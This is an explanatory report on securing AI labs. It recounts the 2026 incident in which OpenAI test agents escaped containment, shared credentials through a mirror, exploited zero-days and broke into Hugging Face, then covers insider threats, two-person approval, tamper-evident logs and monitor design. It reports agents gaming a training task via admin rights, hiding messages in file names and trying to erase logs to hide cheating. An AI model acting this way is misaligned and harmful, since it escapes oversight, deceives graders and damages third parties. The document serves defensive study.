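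Keirstead also said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. If the diode only lets data in, an agent inside cannot contact the internet, whatever software flaws it finds. But the agent also could not send output to a model server outside, so the developer would have to place the model and its weights inside the sealed area. This arrangement suits a developer's own tests better than an outside evaluator's.

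Companies also assume that the programs inside their network are not searching for a way out. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so if it contacts an unknown server, staff can suspect a fault or an intruder. An agent tries other methods when the expected one fails, even on tasks unrelated to hacking. In one training run, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its web browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time stamp. It received a reward, which can reinforce such behaviour.

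Web browsers run code from any site a user visits, so their designers have long expected an attacker to break the sandbox eventually, and they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage (Horatau, 2026). In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau, a security engineer, criticises OpenAI for not expecting the same.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He wants evaluators to reassess the risk whenever an agent gains a new ability. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues against relying on predictions of behaviour at all, because nobody can list everything a model might try. It wants a control outside the model to enforce the boundary. External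 enforcement is the better foundation, since evaluators may not notice that an agent has found a new credential. Reassessment still helps in tests where the boundary has to allow some access.

### Human speed and rare flaws

Many security teams expect attackers to work at human speed and one at a time. A human intruder may scout a network, choose a target and break in over days or weeks. Rapid7, a security company, notes that many detection and response routines still depend on the time between those stages.

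Estimates of how long the July attack took vary. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who put it at hours, compared with weeks for a human. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) summarises a Cloud Security Alliance review that found it lasted about four days: two of reconnaissance, one quiet and one of intense activity. Both estimates could be right if the hours refer only to the most active phase.

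There was also more activity than a human team could easily follow. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log events to analyse. One analyst spending a minute on each would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

Hugging Face used AI for the analysis instead, but the safeguards on leading closed models from Western companies blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face therefore had to run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A company that expects automated attacks should choose and test a model for this work before it needs one.

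Disconnecting an infected laptop, the usual enterprise response, does much less against a group of agents that share what they learn. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Stopping that agent an hour later would have left the credentials available to the other agents. Responders therefore need to be able to stop the whole test at once and revoke every credential that any of its agents could have read.

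Companies have also assumed that zero-days, flaws the vendor doesn't know about, are rare. Finding one took scarce skills, so most companies sensibly concentrated on installing updates for known flaws. OpenAI's agents exploited two zero-days in the same product less than two weeks apart.

The time available to install an update may be shrinking too. The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a reported flaw into a working attack. In the original May 2026 paper, the best model succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). By August, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of them at least once. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI counted many attempts by several models.

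A developer should assume that any service may contain a flaw that an agent can find, and should limit how many services agents can reach. Suppose agents have an independent 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each service during a test. If they can reach ten services, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one flaw (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they can reach only two, the chance is 19 percent.

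### Repairs, rankings and certificates

An ordinary company can often repair a breach by restoring files from a backup, changing passwords and compensating customers, but an AI developer cannot retrieve stolen weights or undo a break-in at another company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July incident to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

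Even repairs to a developer's own systems can be incomplete. On 19 July, agents regained control of OpenAI's mirror using key material that earlier agents had left there. Horatau blames the first clean-up, but a later repair may be at fault, because OpenAI traces the material to earlier activity in the same incident, and much of that activity came after the first clean-up. Either way, staff should delete a compromised service along with everything it stored, and replace every key it could read. For weights, the developer has to rely on controls that stop or slow a theft, such as a cap on outbound data.

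Security teams with thousands of known weaknesses usually rank them by severity and fix the worst first. This works if attackers tend to use one serious flaw at a time. Suppose a review of a mirror finds three weaknesses:

- Many runs share one password (low severity).
- The mirror accepts uploads (low severity).
- The mirror has an outbound connection (medium severity).

None of these weaknesses looks urgent alone, but together they let agents pool their discoveries and attack the one machine that can reach the internet. OpenAI now warns that agents combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that may not be apparent when staff assess each weakness separately. In July, one run retrieved data from Hugging Face by chaining several public web tools, which would not appear on a list of the company's own flaws.

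It is better to rank repairs by how many routes each would close. Removing the mirror's outbound connection would close every route through it to the internet, so that repair should come first despite its medium score.

Customers often ask a supplier for a general security certificate because they cannot inspect its systems. A certificate can be good evidence that a company manages accounts, installs updates and has a plan for incidents, but it is much weaker evidence that a sandbox would contain an agent or that the weights would be safe from state attackers. It may also cover only the public service, not the research cluster.

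Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match industry best practice to the lowest two of the five levels on RAND's scale for protecting research methods. Those two levels do not cover organised criminals or insiders, so anyone relying on a certificate should ask which attackers and systems it covers and how the assessors tested the controls.

### Why research clusters often have weaker protection

Before a change to a customer-facing system reaches users, a second engineer usually reviews it and tests are run, because a mistake could interrupt the service for everyone. Researchers, by contrast, may start many experiments in a day, each with new code, data or packages. They often need to compare checkpoints or build on a colleague's work, and their automated runs need access too. If 200 researchers each waited an hour a day for approvals, the developer would lose 25 eight-hour workdays every day.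 Managers therefore have a strong reason to grant broad access in advance.

OpenAI acknowledges that research runs often lack the safeguards of its products. The July tests ran without its cyber classifiers, its usual product instructions or the automatic reviewer that can block risky commands. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on internal coding than on research. The tests required switching off the classifiers, but silent monitoring would not have distorted the results.

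Companies sometimes know of a stronger design before they use it in research. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that small virtual machines were safer than containers for running agents, and that security should come before performance, The Stack reported. OpenAI required small virtual machines for every workload in the affected research environment only after it discovered the July attack.

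Research clusters nevertheless hold the more sensitive models. These include unreleased models, which may be more capable than any model on sale, and versions without the usual refusals. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the July attack.

Outside pressure does little to correct this, since customers mainly ask about the service they buy. SB 53, a California AI safety law, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but according to Transformer, it sets no minimum standard for those measures.

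Production systems can become insecure even when staff review changes to them. OpenAI notes that production changes rapidly, and that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together create a security gap. OpenAI's agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face.

Developers can keep most research fast if they sort experiments by danger. Work on a small model without tools can keep broad access. An experiment that combines a frontier model, tools and disabled safeguards should have at least as much protection as a public service. OpenAI moved in this direction after July by approving the return of models one workload at a time, with conditions on the network, prompts and monitoring.

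### Protecting a file and protecting knowledge

Much of what makes a developer's models good lies outside the weights, so guarding the weight store perfectly would not protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. These insights often take little data to describe. If outbound traffic from the weight store is capped at 1 Mbit/s, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to copy out, while a six-kilobyte description of a training method takes a twentieth of a second. An employee could also remember the method.

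A thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has these can use the method to improve every later model. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year behind might need nearly three times as much computing power for the same result, although published research closes part of the gap.

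RAND consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to knowledge, including drawing out secrets in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting secrets from former employees. The experts thought even amateurs could feasibly use several of the 44, such as exploiting exposed passwords or misconfigured systems. Like RAND's earlier ratings for weights, these judgments are based on expert opinion rather than test attacks.

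The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the knowledge their work requires. At level 2 of RAND's scale, teams do this informally. Level 3 adds formal compartments with technical controls, and level 4 separates them with encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff cannot work on protected methods remotely, and the developer may provide living quarters on site.

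These rules conflict with research because, as RAND acknowledges, researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. AI tools can also undermine the divisions, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show one team's methods to another.

The experts mostly accepted that the strictest measures were protective and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. RAND allows a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. That can be sensible for methods that rivals will soon discover themselves, but it means strong weight security may do little to stop a competitor from catching up.

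### Were the failures new?

Several security practitioners saw the July incident as an ordinary mistake. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, cites the researcher Martin Boone, who blamed human error and expected an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, another security specialist, called the incident a huge failure of controls. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline considered the techniques old and within reach of any capable human team.

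Horatau adds that much of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability also depended on the environment. The agents' first message board, for example, required no hacking.

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. It argues that companies should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction, proceed step by step or depend on how much one person can keep track of. But it writes that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". Its position is closer to the practitioners' than the word "unprecedented" in its first announcement suggested.

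OpenAI has an interest in making the incident look hard to foresee. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack*, OpenAI also used the hack as an occasion to publish its models' results alongside those of Anthropic's Mythos. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

The critics were judging in hindsight, and some spoke before the full facts were public. Keirstead suspected that nobody was monitoring the environment, but OpenAI's later report describes alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) that he found the agents' work "really impressive". Troy Hunt, founder of the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, told Information Age that both advanced capability and poor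 safeguards may have played a part.

The two readings can be tested against the individual failures of 2026.

| Failure | What textbook practice would have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged notes through the mirror | Read-only packages and separate credentials would have prevented it | Other shared services that agents can write to |
| They reached the internet through the mirror | Removing its outbound connection would have closed this route, even with zero-days in the mirror | Tests that need a live connection |
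| They escaped a container on 19 July | The kernel flaw was public, so an available update would probably have stopped them | Kernel flaws that nobody has reported |
| Staff let the test continue after the June alert | A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would have ended the run | Telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one |
| They broke into Hugging Face | Keeping credentials out of public files would have slowed them | Zero-days in Hugging Face's own systems |
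| Anthropic's models had an open connection | A connection test would have revealed it before the first run | The models' willingness to attack real systems |
| AISI's agents misused the open internet | An allowlist would have blocked many destinations | Misuse of the permitted sites |
| An OpenAI agent escaped through name lookups in September | A name server that forwards nothing would have closed the route | Other supporting services that pass messages on |

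Textbook practice would have closed most of the routes out, which supports the practitioners' view. However, ordinary companies often fall short of the textbook without coming to harm. Horatau himself thinks most medium-sized organisations would recognise OpenAI's failures in their own systems. Agents searched persistently for such mistakes and shared what they found, so mistakes that a company might otherwise have had for years without harm led to a breach within weeks. That supports OpenAI's claim that the threat has changed, even though the defences are familiar.

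Some of the remaining problems have no close equivalent in ordinary companies. Security teams there rarely have to look for cooperation between programs that are supposed to work separately. Willison (2026) wrote in a later post that he could see how OpenAI might not notice a tiny share of its agents leaving messages in file names. Ordinary programs also don't develop a habit of probing their surroundings, as OpenAI's model did in training.

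## How can the risk from insiders be reduced?

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, is careless with it or loses control of it to someone else. Firewalls and sandboxes do little to stop, for example, an engineer whose job includes opening the weight store. Agents under test have similar access, but human insiders require different measures.

### Five kinds of insider

| Insider | Example | Controls that help most | What they may miss |
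|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An engineer copies designs to start his own company | Narrow roles, approval by two people, limits on outbound data | Knowledge he needs for his job |
| Coerced | A foreign agency threatens an engineer's relatives | Approval by two people, a safe way to report threats | Threats against two people at once |
| Careless | A researcher changes a sandbox without a security check | Safe defaults, review of changes, access that expires | Mistakes that the reviewer also overlooks |
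| Impersonated | A hacker takes over an employee's account | Hardware keys, checks on the device, short sessions | A flaw in the login system itself |
| Contractor or supplier with borrowed access | A contractor lets friends use his login | Access to one service, from one managed device, until a fixed date | Misuse of that service in the meantime |

Background checks mainly reduce the risk from malicious insiders. They do little to stop honest employees from being careless or having their accounts stolen.

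Coercion can begin years after an employee passes the checks. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a guide for companies whose staff hold security clearances, therefore requires "aftercare", which includes continued monitoring, welfare support and disciplinary procedures. Welfare support matters for security because an engineer with large debts or threatened relatives is more likely to tell her employer if she expects help instead of dismissal.

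*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that AI tools increase the harm any of these insiders can do. An employee who once had to know where a secret document was can now ask an AI assistant to find it.

### What the known cases involved

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on software for the data centres where the company trains AI models. Prosecutors said that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The case did not concern model weights.

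Ding allegedly copied the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which could defeat a tool that looks for copies of known files. Google learned of some uploads only in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first. Ding told an internal investigator that he had kept the files as evidence of his work. Prosecutors claimed that a colleague scanned Ding's badge three times that same week to make it look as if he was in the building (ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the court documents). A cap on outbound data would not have helped much. If the files came to 50 megabytes, they would have passed through a 1 Mbit/s connection in under seven minutes.

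In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence did not show that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The theft convictions remained, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). As the convictions stand, Ding is a malicious insider but not a proven state agent.

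The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, have not been proven. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, but nearby cameras had recorded Alfozan close to the room about six times that month, although he was not allowed to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

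Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. They also say a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project. But their complaint did not accuse him of spying, and they left open whether he wanted to help himself, a foreign government or both (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). A judge denied him bail in October. He was out on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

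Former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recording device, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that most of its code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three said that employees often modified internal tools, including sandboxes, and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts could be accurate, since the anonymous sources were partly describing the past.

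The same report describes a case of impersonation. The security company Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred intruders in the past, but intruders can now use AI agents to search it.

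In April 2026, members of a private online group used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners. They gained access using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

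The group used a model without authorization, but the reports describe no theft of weights. Anthropic said it was investigating, and there was no sign at the time that the group had got beyond the contractor's environment. Restricting logins to the contractor's managed laptop would have made the credentials much harder to share.

No one is known to have taken weights in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that weights are safe from insiders, because a company may not notice or disclose a theft. The cases do show that insiders have other targets, such as designs, code, conversations and the use of a restricted model.

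### Requiring two people

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action before it can proceed. A developer might require it for exporting a checkpoint, releasing a decryption key or changing who can read the weights. Role-based access limits how many people can start such an action, and dual authorization prevents any of them from completing it alone. It also gives some protection against coercion, since an attacker who threatens one engineer would still need a second person's approval to get the weights.

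Software can enforce this by holding each request until a second person approves it. But whoever administers the software may be able to switch the rule off. A split key is harder to get around, because no single person has the whole key that decrypts the weights. The simplest version works like this:

```
key       1 0 1 1 0
share A   0 1 1 0 1    random
share B   1 1 0 1 1    1 where the key and share A differ, otherwise 0
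```

Each share on its own looks random and reveals nothing about the key. Someone with both shares can restore the key by comparing them position by position.

If a key is split into two shares and both are needed, losing either one makes the key unrecoverable. A threshold scheme avoids this by making, for example, any two of three shares sufficient. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three holders a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the key. One holder alone can't, because for every possible key there is a line through that holder's point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

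Splitting the key protects it only until two holders combine their shares. The machine that combines them then has the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the key. The developer should therefore combine shares only inside protected hardware.

#### How much a second person helps

Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance per year of coming under an attacker's control, whether through greed, threats or a stolen account. The 1 percent is only an illustration. If the chances are independent and n people have access, then:

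```
chance of at least one  =  1 − 0.99ⁿ
chance of at least two  =  1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹
```

The last term in the second line is the chance that the attacker controls exactly one person.

| People with access | One person is enough | Two must approve | Three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

If 50 people can each act alone, reducing the group to 10 cuts the risk to about a quarter. Requiring two approvals instead has a similar effect. Doing both cuts the risk by a factor of more than 90.

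However, these figures depend on the chances being independent, which they often aren't. One reason is collusion. In the group of ten, the attacker has a 9 percent chance of controlling exactly one person. If that person has a one-in-ten chance of persuading a colleague to help, the overall risk rises from 0.4 to about 1.3 percent. A state may also deliberately recruit two people. An attacker who steals accounts doesn't need to persuade anyone, since one flaw in a login system can expose both approvers' accounts. Hacktron's researchers got into several employees' accounts in one operation.

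Rubber-stamping does more damage. If approvers accept half of all requests without reading them, one compromised person has a 50 percent chance of success on the first try, and the risk rises to about 5 percent. It rises further if that person can resubmit the request without anyone asking why the first approver refused it.

**A shared administrator** can also defeat the rule if they can reset both approvers' accounts or add a false approver to the list, because an attacker then needs only that administrator. This adds 1 percentage point to the risk, bringing it to about 1.4 percent. With three such administrators, the risk is about 3.4 percent, eight times the figure in the table.

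A developer can reduce these problems by having the system choose the approver, so that the requester can't pick a friend or the least careful colleague. The approver should see exactly which files would leave and where they would go. Security staff can also occasionally submit false requests that an attentive approver would refuse. Different people should administer the two approvers' accounts.

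The draft SL5 standard repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who give two-person approval, which makes collusion harder, and to consider the risk that needing two people causes delay in an emergency. For an AI developer, this suggests that one person should be able to stop a test or cut off access to the weights, but restoring access should require two.

### Five tiers of staff in the draft SL5 standard

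Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. The details below come from version 0.1.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper checks | The same |
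| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Also acknowledging dual authorization, giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The same kinds of interview | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

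Monitoring also increases with the level. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, it consists of periodic criminal record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, the company closely monitors what custodians do on the most restricted systems.

Ding's case shows why checks at hiring are not enough. He joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began uploading files three years later. A rule on second jobs might not have stopped him either, because prosecutors said he hid his connections to two Chinese companies from Google. An employer can act on such a rule only after it discovers the second job.

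Only SenL-5 staff may have unescorted access to the hardened areas that contain the protected network, and two authorized people must be present there at all times. A SenL-5 custodian must accompany everyone else, including suppliers and SenL-4 staff, and the company logs what they do.

Keeping two people in an area around the clock under this two-person rule takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A developer with three sites needs at least 27. If all 27 custodians can approve operations at every site, the earlier formula gives a 3 percent yearly chance that an attacker controls two of them. The chance falls to about 1 percent if each custodian can approve operations at only one site, because the attacker then needs two at the same site. A developer that needs many custodians should therefore limit each to one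 site.

Thiergart and colleagues call the five tiers the strongest approximation of government clearances that private companies can feasibly achieve, but doubt that they are enough against the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They emphasize dual authorization partly because of their doubts about vetting, since it can still work when vetting misses one person.

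Companies without good vetting may find it hard to get government help. According to *AI Security Priorities*, those without a suitable vetting system cannot bid on classified contracts or see classified threat intelligence. The paper also warns that ordinary background and identity checks may fail to stop recruits who work for a state, including people who use deception to get remote jobs.

### Evidence for insider threat programmes

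An insider threat programme combines computer logs with personnel records and other information about staff, and makes a team responsible for acting on it. In the SL5 draft, the team draws on information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and lawyers, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

NIST argues for insider threat programmes by citing "compelling evidence" that visible behaviour at work, such as lasting disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues, often precedes some kinds of insider crime. This evidence is a reason to combine personnel records with computer logs, but it does not show how many insiders a programme catches or how many innocent people it flags.

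A programme that looks for warning signs such as unhappiness at work could flag many innocent people, because many honest employees are unhappy too. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees will become malicious insiders. Half of those 10 show warning signs first, but so do 10 percent of the other 990. The programme would then flag 5 future insiders and 99 innocent people, so about 95 percent of the people it flags would be innocent. NIST suggests using such signs to focus monitoring, but on these numbers they would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

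The signs are also less useful for other kinds of insider. An employee who is careless, or whose account a hacker has taken over, may be happy at work and get on well with colleagues.

Individual cases do not show how well these programmes work. Google noticed Ding's uploads late, while OpenAI found the recording device about two days after it was installed, judging by the dates in The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. But nobody can count the insiders who escaped notice, or those who decided not to steal because they expected to be caught.

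### What the measures cost

Staff monitoring collects data mostly about honest people. NIST warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns and wants lawyers involved. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they propose is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The Illinois law they cite restricts the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints, which companies often use to unlock secure doors.

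Barring foreign staff from sensitive work would exclude many honest people and do nothing about the risk from an American with large debts. Some managers may want such a ban because Ding is a Chinese citizen and Alfozan a Saudi one. But both men were also permanent residents of the United States, and two cases reveal very little about the many other foreign researchers at AI companies.

The NIST text in the SL5 draft lists citizenship and nationality among possible criteria for screening outside developers. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbid unlawful discrimination in vetting even for government jobs. The SL5 draft does not yet have standards for checking non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices, whose records may be harder to obtain. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to ask everyone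 in a sensitive job about specific risks, such as undisclosed payments or contact with foreign officials.

Security also slows research. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, one person told Reuters. Restricting what researchers can read also makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to attract staff and develop new ideas, because both companies have relied on open internal discussion to do so.

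Monitoring can discourage employees from criticising their company. A programme that treats disgruntlement as a warning sign may flag someone who keeps complaining that a safety test was inadequate. OpenAI staff had warned its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the public knows about those warnings partly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. An insider threat team may struggle to distinguish such people from someone leaking secrets to a competitor.

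OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers after investigating alleged violations of its rules on sensitive information, The AZB reports. The researchers dispute the company's account and worry that the dismissals will make it harder for employees to discuss AI safety. It is unclear from the brief report who is right.

A developer can reduce this conflict by narrowing its confidentiality rules. Staff have good reason to keep quiet about how to get past a control, but they should be free to tell the board or a regulator that the control failed. The insider threat team should not be able to read those reports, and someone outside the management chain should have to approve any investigation of the person who made one.

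## How can anyone tell whether the controls work?

A developer's written rules may require two people to approve every export of weights, while its software allows an export with only one approval. Staff can discover this by reading the records of past exports or by attempting an export with one approval. An outside auditor can do the same if the developer allows it.

### What an access record must hold

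A good record lets an investigator reconstruct a request without relying on anyone's memory. If Mira, the interpretability researcher in the earlier example, reads a checkpoint, the entry might be:

```
time       3 November, 14:02:07 UTC
who        Mira, as interpretability researcher, laptop 0382
what       read checkpoint 88 (1.0 TB), sent to model server 12
approval   request 5531, approved by Tomas, expires 18:02
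result     allowed
```

For an agent, the second line would name the run, the model version and the engineer responsible. The approval line lets a reviewer compare what Tomas agreed to with what Mira did. The log should also include refused requests, because a series of refusals may be the first sign that someone is trying to get unauthorized access.

Records of an AI agent's activity need to be fuller than records of a person's. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. They noted that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators have to work from what the developer saved at the time, including the agent's commands and the replies it received. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response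 Road Map* reports that NIST is considering updating its general guidance on logs to cover such evidence.

### Keeping the record from being altered

OpenAI found that models in its July 2026 tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. The attempts it observed did not affect the logs the grader uses.

The first protection is to store logs on a separate system with its own administrators. Other machines should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them. Blocking read access also stops agents from using the log to exchange messages or to learn what the monitors look for.

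A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} ‖ e_i)        ‖ means "joined to"

h0 = 0000
e1 = "14:02  Mira reads checkpoint 88"         h1 = 3f9a
e2 = "14:40  run 4127 refused at weight store" h2 = b27c
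e3 = "15:10  Mira's session ends"              h3 = 81d0
```

The fingerprints here are invented, and real ones are much longer. If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in e2, recalculating gives a different h2 and therefore a different h3. Deleting e2 also changes h3.

An intruder who controls the log can change an entry and then recalculate the whole chain of fingerprints. The developer therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a place the intruder can't reach, such as an auditor's computer. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite only the past hour's entries undetected. The auditor can store the fingerprints without seeing the entries. If a regulator later asks for the log, the auditor can check that it still matches the fingerprints.

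A chain does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. A compromised server can record a false event or omit a real one, and the chain will preserve the false history. The chain also cannot show whether Mira or someone using her laptop made the request.

Records from the other end of a connection can expose some of these gaps. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga recommends relying on logs from the system that receives an agent's requests, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice is sound. If the weight store's log shows a terabyte sent and the model server's log shows nothing received, staff should find out where the data went.

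### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

```
false alarms per day  =  99,999 × 0.01  ≈  1,000
true alarms per day   =       1 × 0.90  =  0.9
```

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to examine, the developer needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts to examine them all. Because almost every alarm they see is false, they can easily dismiss the real one.

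A second monitor can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently and examines only what the first one flagged, false alarms fall from 1,000 to 10 a day, but the pair catches 81 percent of harmful sessions instead of 90.

The improvement depends on the two monitors making independent mistakes. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 500 false alarms remain. Two copies of the same AI model would probably misjudge many of the same sessions. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. The practices include using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, according to Clubic's French summary, *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*

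The developer also has to measure what share of harmful sessions the monitor catches, usually by planting some. If the monitor catches 9 of 10 planted sessions, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Planted sessions also test the monitor only against attacks that staff thought of.

### Tripwires and volume alarms

A tripwire, or canary, is a decoy that no legitimate work requires, such as a fake credential or a file made to look like a checkpoint. Anyone who uses it has either made an unusual mistake or gone where they should not be. Suppose a set of tripwires catches 30 percent of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm once in a million sessions. With the numbers above, that gives 0.3 true alarms and 0.1 false ones a day, so three in four alarms are real.

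The three agencies recommend canaries for detecting agents that have left their intended boundaries, and OpenAI is adding canaries to its research systems. A canary can't detect an intruder who never touches it, so it can't replace broader monitoring. Staff also have to exclude backup programs and virus scanners from the alerts, because these may open every file they find.

Volume alarms measure how much data leaves. An alarm set at 10 gigabytes a day would detect a fast copy of the weights, but a thief who sends 9 gigabytes a day could take a terabyte in 111 days without setting it off. A second alarm, set at 50 gigabytes in any 30 days, would go off on the sixth day. OpenAI now uses volume detection even on approved connections, which matters because a thief would use one of those if possible.

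### Who may stop a run, and how fast?

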